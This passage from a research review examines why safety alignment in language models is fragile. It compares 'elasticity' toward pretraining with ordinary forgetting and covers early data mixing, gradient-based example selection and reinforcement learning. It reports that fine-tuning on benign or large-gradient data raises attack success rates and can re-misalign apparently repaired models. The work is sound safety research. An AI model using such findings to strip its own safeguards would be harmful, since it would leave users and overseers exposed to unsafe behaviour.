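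Their experiments agree with this pattern. Models trained to be safe became unsafe faster if their safety examples had come from a fixed template, even when the later data was only Alpaca. Models trained to misbehave also lost the misbehavior after a few steps on benign data. The researchers couldn't measure the forces themselves in large models, so the experiments test only the theory's qualitative predictions.

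Huang and colleagues also trained models in one direction, reversed the training until the score matched the original baseline, and then repeated the first stage. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned it. After the reversal, the models also still gave the first stage's examples a higher probability than the base model did. A model can therefore keep traces of earlier training even after its behavior has returned to baseline. The researchers regard this as compatible with elasticity but say that a pull toward pretraining alone doesn't explain it. A misaligned model that developers have apparently repaired may also be easy to misalign again.

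The effect of pretraining volume has another possible explanation. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to small models, those with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. After instruction training, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2% to 3% worse on some tests than a copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. In the spring analogy, more pretraining should make pretraining behavior harder to disturb, but in these experiments it became easier. The decline after fine-tuning didn't appear in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may depend on model size.

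Ordinary forgetting explains more of this evidence than a specific pull toward pretraining does. Alignment is fragile on either account, but the two suggest different remedies. Developers would need far more alignment data if the amount of data were decisive, but if forgetting is the cause, changing how and when the model learns should also help.

### Mixing later data into pretraining

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of when a model is first trained on data. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on music data and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some of the models had already been trained once on part or all of the music data during pretraining. This music data made up at most 300 million tokens, or about 3% of the pretraining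 total.

Right after post-training, all the models predicted music about equally well, so a test at that point would not have shown how they would later differ. After the chemistry stage, the models with more early exposure to music had lost less of this ability.

The researchers then fixed the total amount of music data and varied only how much of it the models saw during pretraining. Saving all of it for post-training gave the best results immediately, but the models retained more after the chemistry stage if they had seen some of it during pretraining. Because the total was the same, this is further evidence against an explanation based only on dataset sizes. Early exposure also helped when the researchers replaced music with instruction data, and in models with 1 billion parameters. *Mix Early, Forget Less* reports the same benefit when relevant data makes up a few percent of the pretraining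 mixture.

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network. The network's response to each feature of its input is the product of two weights, a · b, and the update to each weight is proportional to the other. If both are zero, neither changes. So if pretraining leaves both weights at zero for the music-only features, the network can't learn those features in post-training and has to adapt features that it also uses for other text. Chemistry training then overwrites those shared features. A network exposed to music early has separate music features, which chemistry training doesn't change.

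In this toy network, later training cannot add a feature that is missing after pretraining, much as reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a response that has zero probability. Real networks are less strict, and the models without early exposure to music did learn it. The theory is more useful for explaining why two models with the same skill can differ in how well they keep it.

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from a specialized dataset of about 300 million tokens. After fine-tuning on that same dataset, these models predicted new text from the field better than models without early exposure and forgot less general knowledge. For music, the models without early exposure needed 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same result. Using replay during fine-tuning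 didn't eliminate the difference. The study didn't test whether the specialized skill survives a later, unrelated round of training.

It also shows a risk for small datasets. With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, even a 0.1% share of a long pretraining run could repeat the data so often that the model overfitted. For the 30-million-token set, adding the data only in the last 20 billion tokens of the run worked better. Developers with few examples of good conduct might face the same problem unless they write many varied ones.

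These experiments measured how well models predict music, chemistry, proofs or instructions, not what values they hold. A model can predict honest answers well and still flatter. In the closest test on safety, by Sam and colleagues, the best time to start depended on how the researchers sampled the model's text. After further training, Minder and colleagues' models with early reflections kept an advantage on dilemmas but not on refusals.

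### Choosing examples for later training

Developers can also limit forgetting when they fine-tune a model. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 15,000 harmless examples and measured the size of each example's gradient, which is how strongly it would change an aligned model's weights. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways. The table shows how often attacks succeeded afterwards.

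| Examples used | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but the models learned the new tasks slightly less well. The method needs no safety data, so a customer could use it without access to the developer's alignment examples.

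Bach and colleagues interpret the result as elasticity. The models trained on large-gradient examples ended closer to the pretrained model's distribution than the other fine-tuned models did. But the evidence on the direction of the updates is weak, and the researchers call it preliminary. Many of the large-gradient examples had a terse target answer where the aligned model would have written a long one. Training a model to change its format may disturb its refusals, whether or not the model tends to return to its pretrained behavior.

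### When reinforcement learning is no longer small

The elasticity theorem depends on the alignment data being much smaller than the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning could change that if developers use as much compute for it as for pretraining. If a model trained on 1 trillion tokens of its own attempts after 5 trillion tokens of pretraining, the ratio of pretraining to alignment data would be 5 instead of 10,000, and the theorem would predict that the effects of alignment training are much more durable.

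But pretraining tokens and reinforcement learning tokens aren't equivalent. Pretraining supplies a correct answer for every token, while a pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit for a whole attempt. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning also goes into generating attempts rather than updating the weights.

A long training run may make good conduct more durable if it rewards that conduct. But a run that rewards mathematics and programming after alignment is finished is itself a very large disturbance, so the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes a disturbance much smaller than the alignment data. If the forgetting account is right, such a run would erode the model's values unless the tasks also exercised them. OpenAI's experiment suggests that this erosion isn't inevitable, since most of the alignment scores rose during reinforcement learning that had nothing to do with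 safety. Training a model on its own attempts may also disturb it less than imitation does, as Bansal and colleagues found on unrelated benchmarks.

The studies of drift offer little direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues found rebound when they used preference training to reverse earlier fine-tuning, but that method uses fixed pairs of answers. Huang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, as did Feng and colleagues. We therefore don't know whether a model trained for a very long time with reinforcement learning would drift toward its pretraining behavior or toward the habits that earned it rewards.
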